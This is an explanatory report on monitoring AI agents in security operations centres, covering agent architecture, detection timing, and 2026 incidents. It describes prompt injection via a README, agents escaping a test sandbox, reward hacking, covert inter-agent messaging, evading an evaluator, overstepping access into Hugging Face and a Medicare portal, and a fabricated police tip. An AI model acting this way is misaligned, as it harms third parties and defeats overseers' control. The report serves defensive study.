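# Security monitoring of AI agents at machine speed and its integration with security operations centres

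## AI agents and the security operations centre

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The tools may let it run commands, change files, query a database or send email. Organisations use agents for software development, customer support, purchasing and maintaining their own machines. Security monitoring of these agents means recording what they do, identifying harmful actions and stopping them before the damage spreads.

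Many organisations already monitor people and ordinary software through a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to handle agents within their established security frameworks. It gives the reason that AI systems run on the same kind of hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats. NIST, the US standards institute, gives similar advice on incident response in general, which it wants organisations to integrate across their operations. Speed makes it difficult to monitor agents this way, because SOCs developed their working methods for events that a person has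 time to read, and the six agencies warn that agentic processes "can outpace human monitoring capability".

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that can act on what it writes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how the two interact in the documentation for its agent-building kit. The program sends the model the user's instruction, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for one action, such as running a command, reading a file or calling an API (an interface through which one piece of software uses another). The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

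In Anthropic's worked example, a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is a code file. The model's first reply requests the command that runs the tests, and the program runs it and returns three failures. Its second reply requests two files, the code and its tests, and the program returns their contents. Its third requests an edit to the code and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is plain text that reports the fix, and the run ends. The user's one sentence led to four model calls and five tool calls, and a harder task can chain dozens of tool calls.

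A session is one run of this kind, in which one agent works on one task from first instruction to last action. Its trace is the linked record of its model calls, tool calls and results. Without the trace, an investigator has little evidence, because the computer's own records of the session above would show two test runs, two file reads and one file change, and a programmer's work leaves similar records. The trace links those five events to the instruction that led to them and to what the model read just before each one.

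An agent's model requests each tool call and the surrounding program carries it out, so other software can check the call and refuse it before it runs. Anthropic's developer kit lets developers attach such checks. Blocking one call does not stop the agent, because the refusal goes back to the model as the tool's result and the model typically tries another approach.

Within a session, an agent's memory is its context window, the text that the model receives on each call. Instructions, earlier replies, tool inputs and tool outputs accumulate there. When the window nears its limit, Anthropic's kit replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the session. An agent hundreds of calls into a task may therefore no longer have a rule it started with, and an investigator who looks only at the final context will not find the missing rule. Some agents also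 keep a long-term store that carries over between sessions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists poisoned long-term memory among the ways an attacker can keep control across sessions.

An agent can also start sub-agents for parts of a task. In Anthropic's kit, a sub-agent returns only its final answer to the parent, so a monitor that reads only the parent's context will miss the steps the sub-agent took to reach that answer.

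All this work requires credentials such as passwords, API keys and access tokens. An agent's credentials determine the most damage it can do, whatever its instructions are. The six agencies recommend that every agent have its own agent identity, which is an account and credentials that it shares with no person or other agent.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By May 2026 it had become the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services, according to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In July 2026 the project that maintains the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the agent's program, the host, connects to as many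 servers as it needs. In an example from the specification's section on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host sends a tool's name, get_weather, with the argument "New York", and the server returns a line of text with the temperature. A call that empties a customer database has the same form, with a different name and argument.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), only the host has the full conversation and no server can see into another, so a single server's log holds just part of a session. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has also had no sessions of its own. Each request stands alone, so an organisation that wants to know which calls belong to one agent's run has to record that link itself. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data.

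### How a security operations centre works

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US non-profit research company, defines the SOC as the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response". The following example, with invented times, shows how the parts fit together when an ordinary alert involves no agent.

At 14:00 an employee opens a malicious attachment, and the document starts a script on her laptop. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each machine, records its processes, files and connections, and can isolate it. On the laptop, the EDR software records that a word processor has started a command shell and that the shell has connected to an unfamiliar address. It forwards both records to the security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects logs, runs detection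 rules over them and raises alerts.

The SIEM has to put the records into a common form before it can compare them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) gives the example of one product labelling the origin of a connection "src_ip" and another labelling it "sourceAddress". The SIEM must also align timestamps from different time zones. A rule can then look for the pattern, in this case a word processor starting a shell on a machine that contacts a new address within ten minutes. SIEM rules commonly run at set intervals. If this one runs every five minutes, it finds the match at 14:05, and the SIEM raises an alert and adds it to a queue.

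An analyst reaches the alert at 14:25 and begins triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and who handles it. He checks whether the IT department has been installing anything, reads through the processes that the EDR software recorded, and by 14:35 is satisfied that the attack is real. He then starts the playbook for malicious attachments. A playbook is a written or automated sequence of steps for handling one kind of alert. This one runs on the centre's SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which is software that runs response steps across other tools. The playbook has the EDR software cut the laptop off from the network, revokes the employee's credentials and blocks the outside address at the firewall, so that by 14:37 the attacker can do nothing more.

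Time to detect is the time from the first harmful action to the alert, in this case five minutes. Time to contain is the time from the first harmful action until the attacker, or the agent, can do no further harm, in this case 37 minutes. Software accounts for seven of those 37 minutes, and the other thirty passed while the alert waited in the queue and the analyst handled it.

Removing the analyst would save most of that time, but analysts also catch mistakes such as false positives, which are alerts raised when nothing is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate finds that security teams more often err towards collecting too much and alerting too often, until analysts suffer "alert fatigue" and miss real incidents or respond to them late. When an analyst reviews alerts, a false positive takes up a few minutes of their attention. A badly configured SOAR platform can respond to one by isolating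 a machine or user that was behaving normally, interrupting the service that depended on it. The directorate therefore considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team. Containing agents at machine speed still requires that kind of automation, so the accuracy of alerts matters more than it did when a person checked each one.

### Three ways agents cause harm

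Agents can figure in an incident in three ways, which leave the SOC with different evidence and different means of stopping the harm.

**A hijacked agent** belongs to the organisation, but an outsider has taken control of it. One common method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant whose user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to a project's README file that tells any AI to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file, the line enters the model's context, and the model requests the command. In direct injection, the attacker types into the agent's own input. Dehghantanha judges that filtering the text and marking it off from the user's instructions help but are not yet reliable.

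An attacker can also hijack an agent through a tool. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, because the agent's own trusted account performs every action and the audit logs look legitimate.

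A misbehaving agent does harm without any attacker. The same guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they cause restarts. The agent has met its goal as written but left the system open to attack. Detection rules based on signs of an intruder, such as a stolen password or a hostile address, have little to match in this case.

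**An attacking agent** is controlled by someone outside the organisation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents can scout a target, adapt their methods of breaking in and coordinate deceptive messages to staff without a person directing each move. The organisation has no execution trace from the agent and cannot switch it off. It sees only the effects on its own systems, in SIEM and EDR records, and can respond only by closing off access.

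An organisation has more control over its own agents, because it can record the trace, revoke the credentials and halt the process whether or not an attacker is involved. The investigation that follows depends on whether the agent was hijacked or misbehaved on its own. After a hijacking, investigators look for the text or tool that carried the attack and for other agents that encountered it. After misbehaviour, they look for other agents with the same goal and permissions. Some incidents fall between the two. The six agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The attacker is an employee and hides nothing from the agent, but for the SOC the incident is closer to hijacking, because the harmful purpose came from a person and reached the agent through its input.

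### Monitoring agents and using agents to monitor

A SOC can also use agents as analysts, which is easily confused with monitoring agents but is a separate subject. Lazer and colleagues cite a worldwide shortage of nearly four million security workers as one reason for the interest in agent analysts. They contrast older monitoring, which compares events with fixed rules and thresholds, with agents that keep earlier events in memory, extend an investigation to related users and machines, and fetch more logs on their own. Such an agent may work only on stolen passwords and never examine another agent, while a SOC can monitor thousands of agents using only ordinary SIEM rules.

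An AI agent in a security operations centre (SOC) can triage alerts about other agents, which may be the only way to keep up with the volume. The SOC's agent also needs monitoring, and its work consists largely of reading material that attackers wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. If a SOC agent is also authorised to isolate machines or revoke credentials, an attacker who hijacks it can do the same.

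### An example organisation

In a hypothetical organisation, 2,000 agents each make 500 tool calls a day. Together they make one million calls a day, or nearly twelve a second averaged over 24 hours. If every session were as short as the repair of auth.ts, each agent would complete 100 sessions a day.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends always keeping a person in the loop who can deny tool calls. Reviewing one million calls a day at five seconds each would take about 1,390 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of about 174 people. Few organisations would pay for that, and people approving a call every five seconds would soon stop reading the calls.

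Averages also don't show how unevenly an agent works. An agent in the example organisation makes 500 calls on a usual day, or roughly one every three minutes, but in a burst it makes 30 a minute. At that rate it would reach its usual daily total in under 17 minutes. A hijacked agent that kept up such a burst for the 37 minutes the SOC took to contain the malicious attachment would make 1,110 calls.

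## How fast detection and response have to be

An organisation can work out how fast its monitoring has to be by counting the actions an agent completes before anyone stops it. Time to contain is the sum of four delays. Log delay is the time a record takes to reach the SIEM. Detection delay is the wait until a rule examines the record and raises an alert. Triage delay runs from the alert until an analyst decides that it is real, and response delay from that decision until the agent can do no further harm. Multiplying the sum by the agent's rate of action gives the count:

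*actions before containment = action rate × (log delay + detection delay + triage delay + response delay)*

Suppose an agent in the example organisation starts copying customer records during a burst of 30 calls a minute. The logs of its calls take 1 minute to reach the SIEM. The relevant rule runs every 5 minutes, so the log of the first harmful call waits 2.5 minutes on average. The alert then spends 20 minutes in the queue, and the response takes another 5. The total is 28.5 minutes, during which the agent makes 855 calls at that rate.

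The queue accounts for 600 of those actions and the rule's schedule for only 75. If the organisation bought streaming detection, which examines each record as it arrives, but kept the queue, the agent would still complete 780 actions. With streaming detection and an automatic response that took 15 seconds from first action to containment, the agent would complete about 8.

An organisation can use the same calculation to set a time budget, dividing the number of actions it can tolerate by the agent's rate. If it could bear the loss of 60 customer records and the agent copies one per call at 30 calls a minute, the budget is two minutes. Log delay uses half of that, and no analyst can reliably investigate an alert in the minute that remains. At its usual pace of one call every three minutes, the agent would take only about ten actions in 28.5 minutes, and an analyst would have time to investigate.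 Slowing the agent therefore helps as much as speeding up the SOC. A cap of five calls a minute would cut the 855 actions to about 143 without any change to the monitoring.

Harm does not always grow with the number of calls, since one call can delete a database while 800 may only read public web pages. Averages also hide long overnight delays. At 30 calls a minute, an agent takes 5,400 more actions while an alert waits three hours for the morning shift. If one poisoned document hijacks ten agents, the total is ten times as high. When no rule matches what the agent is doing, the detection delay has no upper limit.

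### How fast attackers move

The figures below on how quickly attackers move after breaking in come from CrowdStrike, Google's Mandiant and Sysdig. All three sell defences, so they have a commercial reason to publicise the fastest cases.

Breakout time is the time from an attacker's first access until they move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began taking data within four minutes. A SOC that needs 28.5 minutes would stop the average intruder half a minute before breakout if it noticed the first step, but would be too late for faster intruders. CrowdStrike bases its figures on its own threat hunters' work and tracks more than 280 named adversaries, but its announcement doesn't say how many intrusions the average covers or how much their breakout times varied.

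In its August threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. In another campaign, attackers abusing someone else's access to AI models sent nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. At that rate, about 1,700 a second, a response within 15 seconds would still have let about 25,000 requests through. The report covers the 12 months to 30 June 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), its totals are not comparable with those in earlier editions, because it also counts automated attacks and they counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard.

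Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the median time between break-in and hand-off as 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. However, the second group may not start work on the victim's network immediately. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed before the second group became active. Hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

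In more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations, Mandiant found that attackers went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. The sample is large but leaves out attacks nobody investigated. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. For many victims in the sample, shortening a 20-minute alert queue would have made no difference, because the queue held no alert about the attack.

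Two cases show how fast attacks can move when AI does much of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each campaign. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. At two a second, it would make 3,420 requests during a response that took 28.5 minutes. The account covers one operation and comes from the company whose model the attackers used. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the request rate is not a direct measure of successful theft.

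*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives exact times for an intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. At 18:23:44 an attacker used a known flaw to connect to an internet-facing notebook server, a tool for running code in a browser. Within 30 seconds the attacker was searching it for credentials. About an hour later, at 19:26:31, the attacker first used a stolen cloud key. The attacker requested a login key for an internal server 21 seconds after that, logged in at 19:30:30 and had finished copying a database by 19:32:23. Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but his timestamps span nearly 69 minutes.

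Clark attributes the work after the break-in to an AI agent based on the commands. They cut output to 30 or 40 lines, which suits a model with limited context, and included a stray comment in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." They also queried a database table that the attacker had apparently guessed at. The evidence comes from one intrusion and is indirect, since only the attacker has the agent's trace. Clark does not say whether the target was a decoy.

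Going by the timestamps, a SOC that took 28.5 minutes to respond to the first connection would have acted at 18:52, well before the first cloud call. The attacker already had the credentials by then, so the SOC would have had to revoke them as well as isolate the server. If the first alert had come from the cloud call, the same SOC would have acted at 19:55, more than 22 minutes after the attacker had the database. A 15-second response to that call would have come six seconds before the request for the login key.

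None of these figures covers an organisation's own agents. A hijacked agent needs no breakout time because it already holds valid credentials, and it may be able to reach the customer database with its first call.

### How long developers took to find their own agents' actions

Outside attackers worked in minutes, but two AI developers took weeks to discover what their own agents had done. No one had instructed either agent to attack.

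On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, another 29 days later.

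OpenAI had started that review after its agents' July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said the second delay occurred because it wanted to complete its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. But exploiting the flaw required no password, and Services Australia did not have the warning it needed to look for the flaw until OpenAI wrote.

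After OpenAI emailed its warning, almost 36 more hours passed before Services Australia's security team began triage. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which the team checked once a day. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. An organisation that expects warnings about other people's agents needs someone to watch the address that receives them.

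In the second incident, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and listed unsolved murders. Claude submitted a single tip through a web form, claiming to recall someone matching a description near the scene. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they had not known about the tip until then, and found it in their records marked as spam, so it had never reached a detective.

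Detection took most of the time in both cases, up to 54 of 83 days for the Medicare breach and 72 of 81 for the tip. Faster monitoring can shorten only that part. The remaining 29 and nine days depended on when each company chose to contact an outsider. A SOC can settle that decision in advance by setting a separate deadline for giving first notice, before the investigation is complete. Both cases came from developers' own testing and research and are public because the companies disclosed them, so they cannot be used to estimate how long an ordinary business takes to notice such incidents or how often it never does.

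Even a 15-second response would not have prevented the false tip, because the agent submitted it in one call. Halting the agent afterwards would have left the tip in the police's records. But quick detection would have let Anthropic warn the police that night.

### What proactive monitoring adds

Proactive monitoring covers what an organisation does before an alert indicates harm. It includes limiting an agent's permissions, which reduces the damage each action can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent only the access its approved tasks need. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. They suggest rules that automatically narrow an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so it can continue some of its work while an analyst investigates.

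Analysts can also hunt for weak signals, events too ordinary to justify an alert by themselves. The Medicare agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. One refused request is routine for software that browses the web, but repeated attempts to get past refusals in a single session are worth investigating. In the Sysdig case, the attacker sent 12 cloud requests in 22 seconds through 11 different network addresses. A rule that counted requests per address would have recorded only one or two from each, but a hunter who grouped them by the stolen key would have seen a burst. Kutscher similarly advises treating routine malware alerts as warnings that a second, more damaging group may be about to break in. Hunting lets an investigation start earlier, but it takes analysts' time and many leads come to nothing. CrowdStrike found that detections triggered by AI agents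 now produce 2.5 times as many threat leads as manual activity.

The third measure is to check an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. None of the actions it catches are completed before containment. However, the agent has to wait for every check, and a wrong refusal interrupts legitimate work. In the example organisation, where each agent makes 500 calls a day, a half-second check would add about four minutes per agent per day, which most tasks could absorb.

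### Permissions, speed and later review

Some security specialists think fast detection gets too much attention. Thyaga Vasudevan, an executive at the security vendor Skyhigh Security, argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *The SOC Is Entering the Age of Agentic AI* that a hijacked agent can use approved accounts for work that looks routine, so a system built to notice unusual behaviour may never raise an alert, or may raise one only after the harm is done. He would have organisations decide what each agent may do, check high-risk actions before they run, and keep detection as a later line of defence. His company sells security products, but the six government agencies, which do not, also put strict limits on access ahead of any later measures.

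The incidents support this argument well. In the Sysdig case, if the stolen cloud credentials had lacked permission to read the login key, that route to the database would have been closed, however slow the SOC was. In Philadelphia, Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or making destructive submissions but, as Hutchinson reports, did not forbid it to submit forms. A browser tool that could not submit forms to outside sites would have prevented the false tip.

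Permissions have gaps, though. OpenAI's agent had no permission to read Services Australia's internal files, but it found a flaw that let it read them. Other agents need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. A procurement agent has to be able to approve payments, and any limit strict enough to stop every bad payment would make the agent useless. Permissions also go out of date. In the agencies' example, the organisation reviewed its procurement agent's access only when it first deployed the agent. Monitoring covers what permissions miss, and its speed matters most where an agent's legitimate access is broad.

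A related objection is that most of what agents do can safely wait for review. If an agent edits its own copy of a codebase, the change harms no one until somebody merges it, so a reviewer can inspect it the next day. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an organisation that followed this advice strictly would have little need for a 15-second response. But many organisations already use agents more widely, including for purchasing and maintaining live systems. It makes sense for them to sort actions by the harm they can do.

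Later review is safe only if the organisation can still undo the action when the reviewer reaches it. A deleted file is recoverable while a backup exists, and a leaked password is harmless once somebody has changed it, unless an attacker used it first. Reading data can be harder to reverse than changing it, because nobody can retrieve customer records after they leave the network. Reviewers also need logs, but Kutscher reports that some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. The review also needs a deadline, because without one it can take as long as the 72 days Anthropic took to find the police tip.

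Sorting makes the volume manageable. If one in a thousand of the example organisation's daily calls could do immediate, permanent harm, people would have 1,000 calls to approve each day. At a full minute each, that would take under 17 hours, or about two people's shifts instead of 174. The organisation would need cover at night and at weekends, and agents would sometimes wait for an answer, but approvers would have time to read each call.

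The agencies' guidance places human control at the same points: mandatory approval before certain decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and audit and reversal afterwards. Tight permissions come first because they reduce the number of actions that need these controls. For the remaining actions, an organisation can decide when to apply human control by considering whether it could undo the harm and how quickly the harm would build up.

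| Can the organisation undo the harm? | How quickly does it build up? | Example | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | At once, in a single action | Paying a new supplier, deleting data that has no backup, submitting a form to an outside body | Before: the action waits for an automatic check or a person's approval |
| No | Over many actions | Copying a customer database in small batches | During: automatic containment within seconds, then review by an analyst |
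| Yes | Quickly, across many systems | Changing settings on hundreds of live machines | During: an automatic pause, with an analyst deciding within minutes whether to reverse the changes |
| Yes | Slowly, or only after a later step | Editing draft code that a person must merge | After: review by a fixed deadline, before the merge and while the records still exist |

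## What was detected, and when, in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's security team, which faced an outside attacker, and OpenAI's, which was responsible for the agents, both had a chance to stop them. Both companies' tools raised alerts, but the intrusion ran from Saturday morning until Monday afternoon, and OpenAI took another week to learn that its own agents were behind it.

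The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software through a known flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, gave them no direct internet access. However, they could install software packages from a server called Artifactory, and they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that server. All times below are in UTC.

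### OpenAI's early warnings

Agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report mentions no action that followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find out which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

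Detection and most of the triage had worked, but staff misjudged how serious the finding was. Agents had created administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before, and they kept using that level of access until 4 July, when their traffic knocked the server out. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials eight days after the port sweep.

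OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public internet again. Agents still faced the same unsolvable tasks and soon set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detection and response were not aware of the first board or its significance at the time, although responders had identified it on 27 June. If that finding had reached them, they might have kept the evaluations off.

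OpenAI now accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June the responders already had the right explanation, so hindsight is a weak excuse for that day. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the on-call staff trusted the sandbox to hold, thought the sweep was normal benchmark behaviour or lacked the authority to halt a test.

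### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces the company's summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions that took place between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July.

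The agents spent Thursday and Friday mostly on preparation. They took over another organisation's public test server, which became their base, and looked for ways in. On Saturday 11 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems:

- At 04:38 a Hugging Face server processed a booby-trapped dataset and returned its own configuration, including credentials.
- At 16:07 the agents ran their first command on one of these servers.
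- At 19:53 they gained full control of a node, one of the machines on which Hugging Face runs its software.
- At 22:43 a stolen credential made them administrators of several clusters, in this case groups of nodes under common management.

The first two times come from OpenAI and the last two from Hugging Face, and the companies' records do not match exactly. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives 4 hours 53 minutes from the first foothold to control of a node. That puts the foothold at 15:00, over an hour before the first command on OpenAI's list.

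An ordinary SOC could have acted within these intervals. If it had received an alert at 19:53 and taken 28.5 minutes, as in the earlier example, it would have acted by 20:22, more than two hours before the agents controlled several clusters. Someone who first read the alert at nine on Sunday morning could still have acted before the agents collected production database passwords that afternoon and copied source code at 00:50 on Monday. Some single steps were much faster. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, by Rohit Hatagale of the security firm SecureLayer7, reports that the stolen credential gave the agents control of two clusters within one second, too quickly for an analyst to intervene between the first and the second.

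Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. Both noze and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, give this date. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates the containment to 16 July, but that is the day of the public disclosure. The last recovered action came 39.5 hours after the agents took control of the clusters, and the agents completed 5,022 of the recovered actions on Sunday and Monday.

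Even on Saturday, the agents together averaged 5.3 recorded actions a minute, far fewer than the 30 a minute that a single agent reaches in the example organisation's bursts. The total leaves out any actions Hugging Face failed to recover. It also includes commands on the outside server, which Hugging Face could not have seen at the time, so it overstates how many chances the company's tools had to notice the attack.

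The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. OpenAI found that the agents had also run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Why the alert did not bring a response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the compromise. Language models sort through the company's security telemetry to separate real signals from noise, and the compromise was flagged by correlating several signals into one incident. According to the account of 27 July, several layers of the company's defences had raised signals, including its SIEM and its analysis of running programs, but the severity of the alert did not rise as it should have.

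Later commentators read this account in two ways. According to noze, the signals were never correlated during the attack. Hatagale writes that the software did combine them into a coherent attack signal but failed to raise its severity and page the on-call team. Tech Trenches and the security vendor Anzenna also describe a correct alert that reached nobody on call.

Their version is more likely because it fits both of Hugging Face's statements. The software detected the attack, as the company first reported, but gave the alert too low a severity to page anyone at the weekend. Hugging Face's fix supports this reading, because the company changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

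About 46 hours passed between the agents' first command on a production server and their last recovered action. The explanation for this delay depends heavily on when the correlated alert appeared, and the first disclosure does not give that time. Detection was slow if the alert appeared on Monday morning. If it appeared on Saturday evening, nobody reviewed it for most of the 46 hours, and faster detection would have gained little.

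SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. According to noze, the agents sent their commands and results through ordinary public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself. These services' addresses have good reputations, so a rule that looks for hostile addresses would not have flagged the traffic.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

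OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company the next day, 17 July. OpenAI was a customer and wanted to find out whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related API calls linked to Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. Some had found a signing key that agents involved in the earlier incident had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to give themselves administrator access again.

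Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Before then, at 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which an attacker might use to interfere with the monitoring. At 15:59 the agents took control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. A response within 28.5 minutes of the alert would have come by about 12:32, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

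Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

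The two companies held matching evidence. OpenAI might have made the connection on 17 July by searching its agents' outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's addresses, and Hugging Face might have made it by asking OpenAI about the hostname as soon as it noticed the hostname in its own evidence. When a supplier reports an attack, an organisation that runs agents has to check whether those agents carried it out, in addition to the usual check for whether it is among the victims.

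### The monitoring OpenAI was not running

OpenAI had removed many safeguards from the evaluations to measure the most its models could do. The evaluations ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. In what it calls preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

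OpenAI was also not monitoring the agents' reasoning. Current models work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they act, and a model-based monitor can read this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI already did this for its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research workloads such as ExploitGym. It removed the other safeguards because they would have lowered the scores it wanted to measure. A monitor that only reads and raises alerts would not have lowered them, because it leaves the agent free to act.

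OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face". By OpenAI's timeline, that means before 04:38 on 10 July. An agent had first reached the internet more than two days before that time, so the page could have come when OpenAI says it would and still have been after the escape.

The claim is plausible because OpenAI found the agents "highly explicit" in their writing about their attempts to deceive the evaluator, so a monitor would have had plain statements to detect. However, OpenAI made the estimate after the fact, about a system it had expanded because of this incident, and it does not report how often the system raises false alarms. A page alone would not have ended the runs either, since on 27 June staff received an alert, understood it and let the agents continue.

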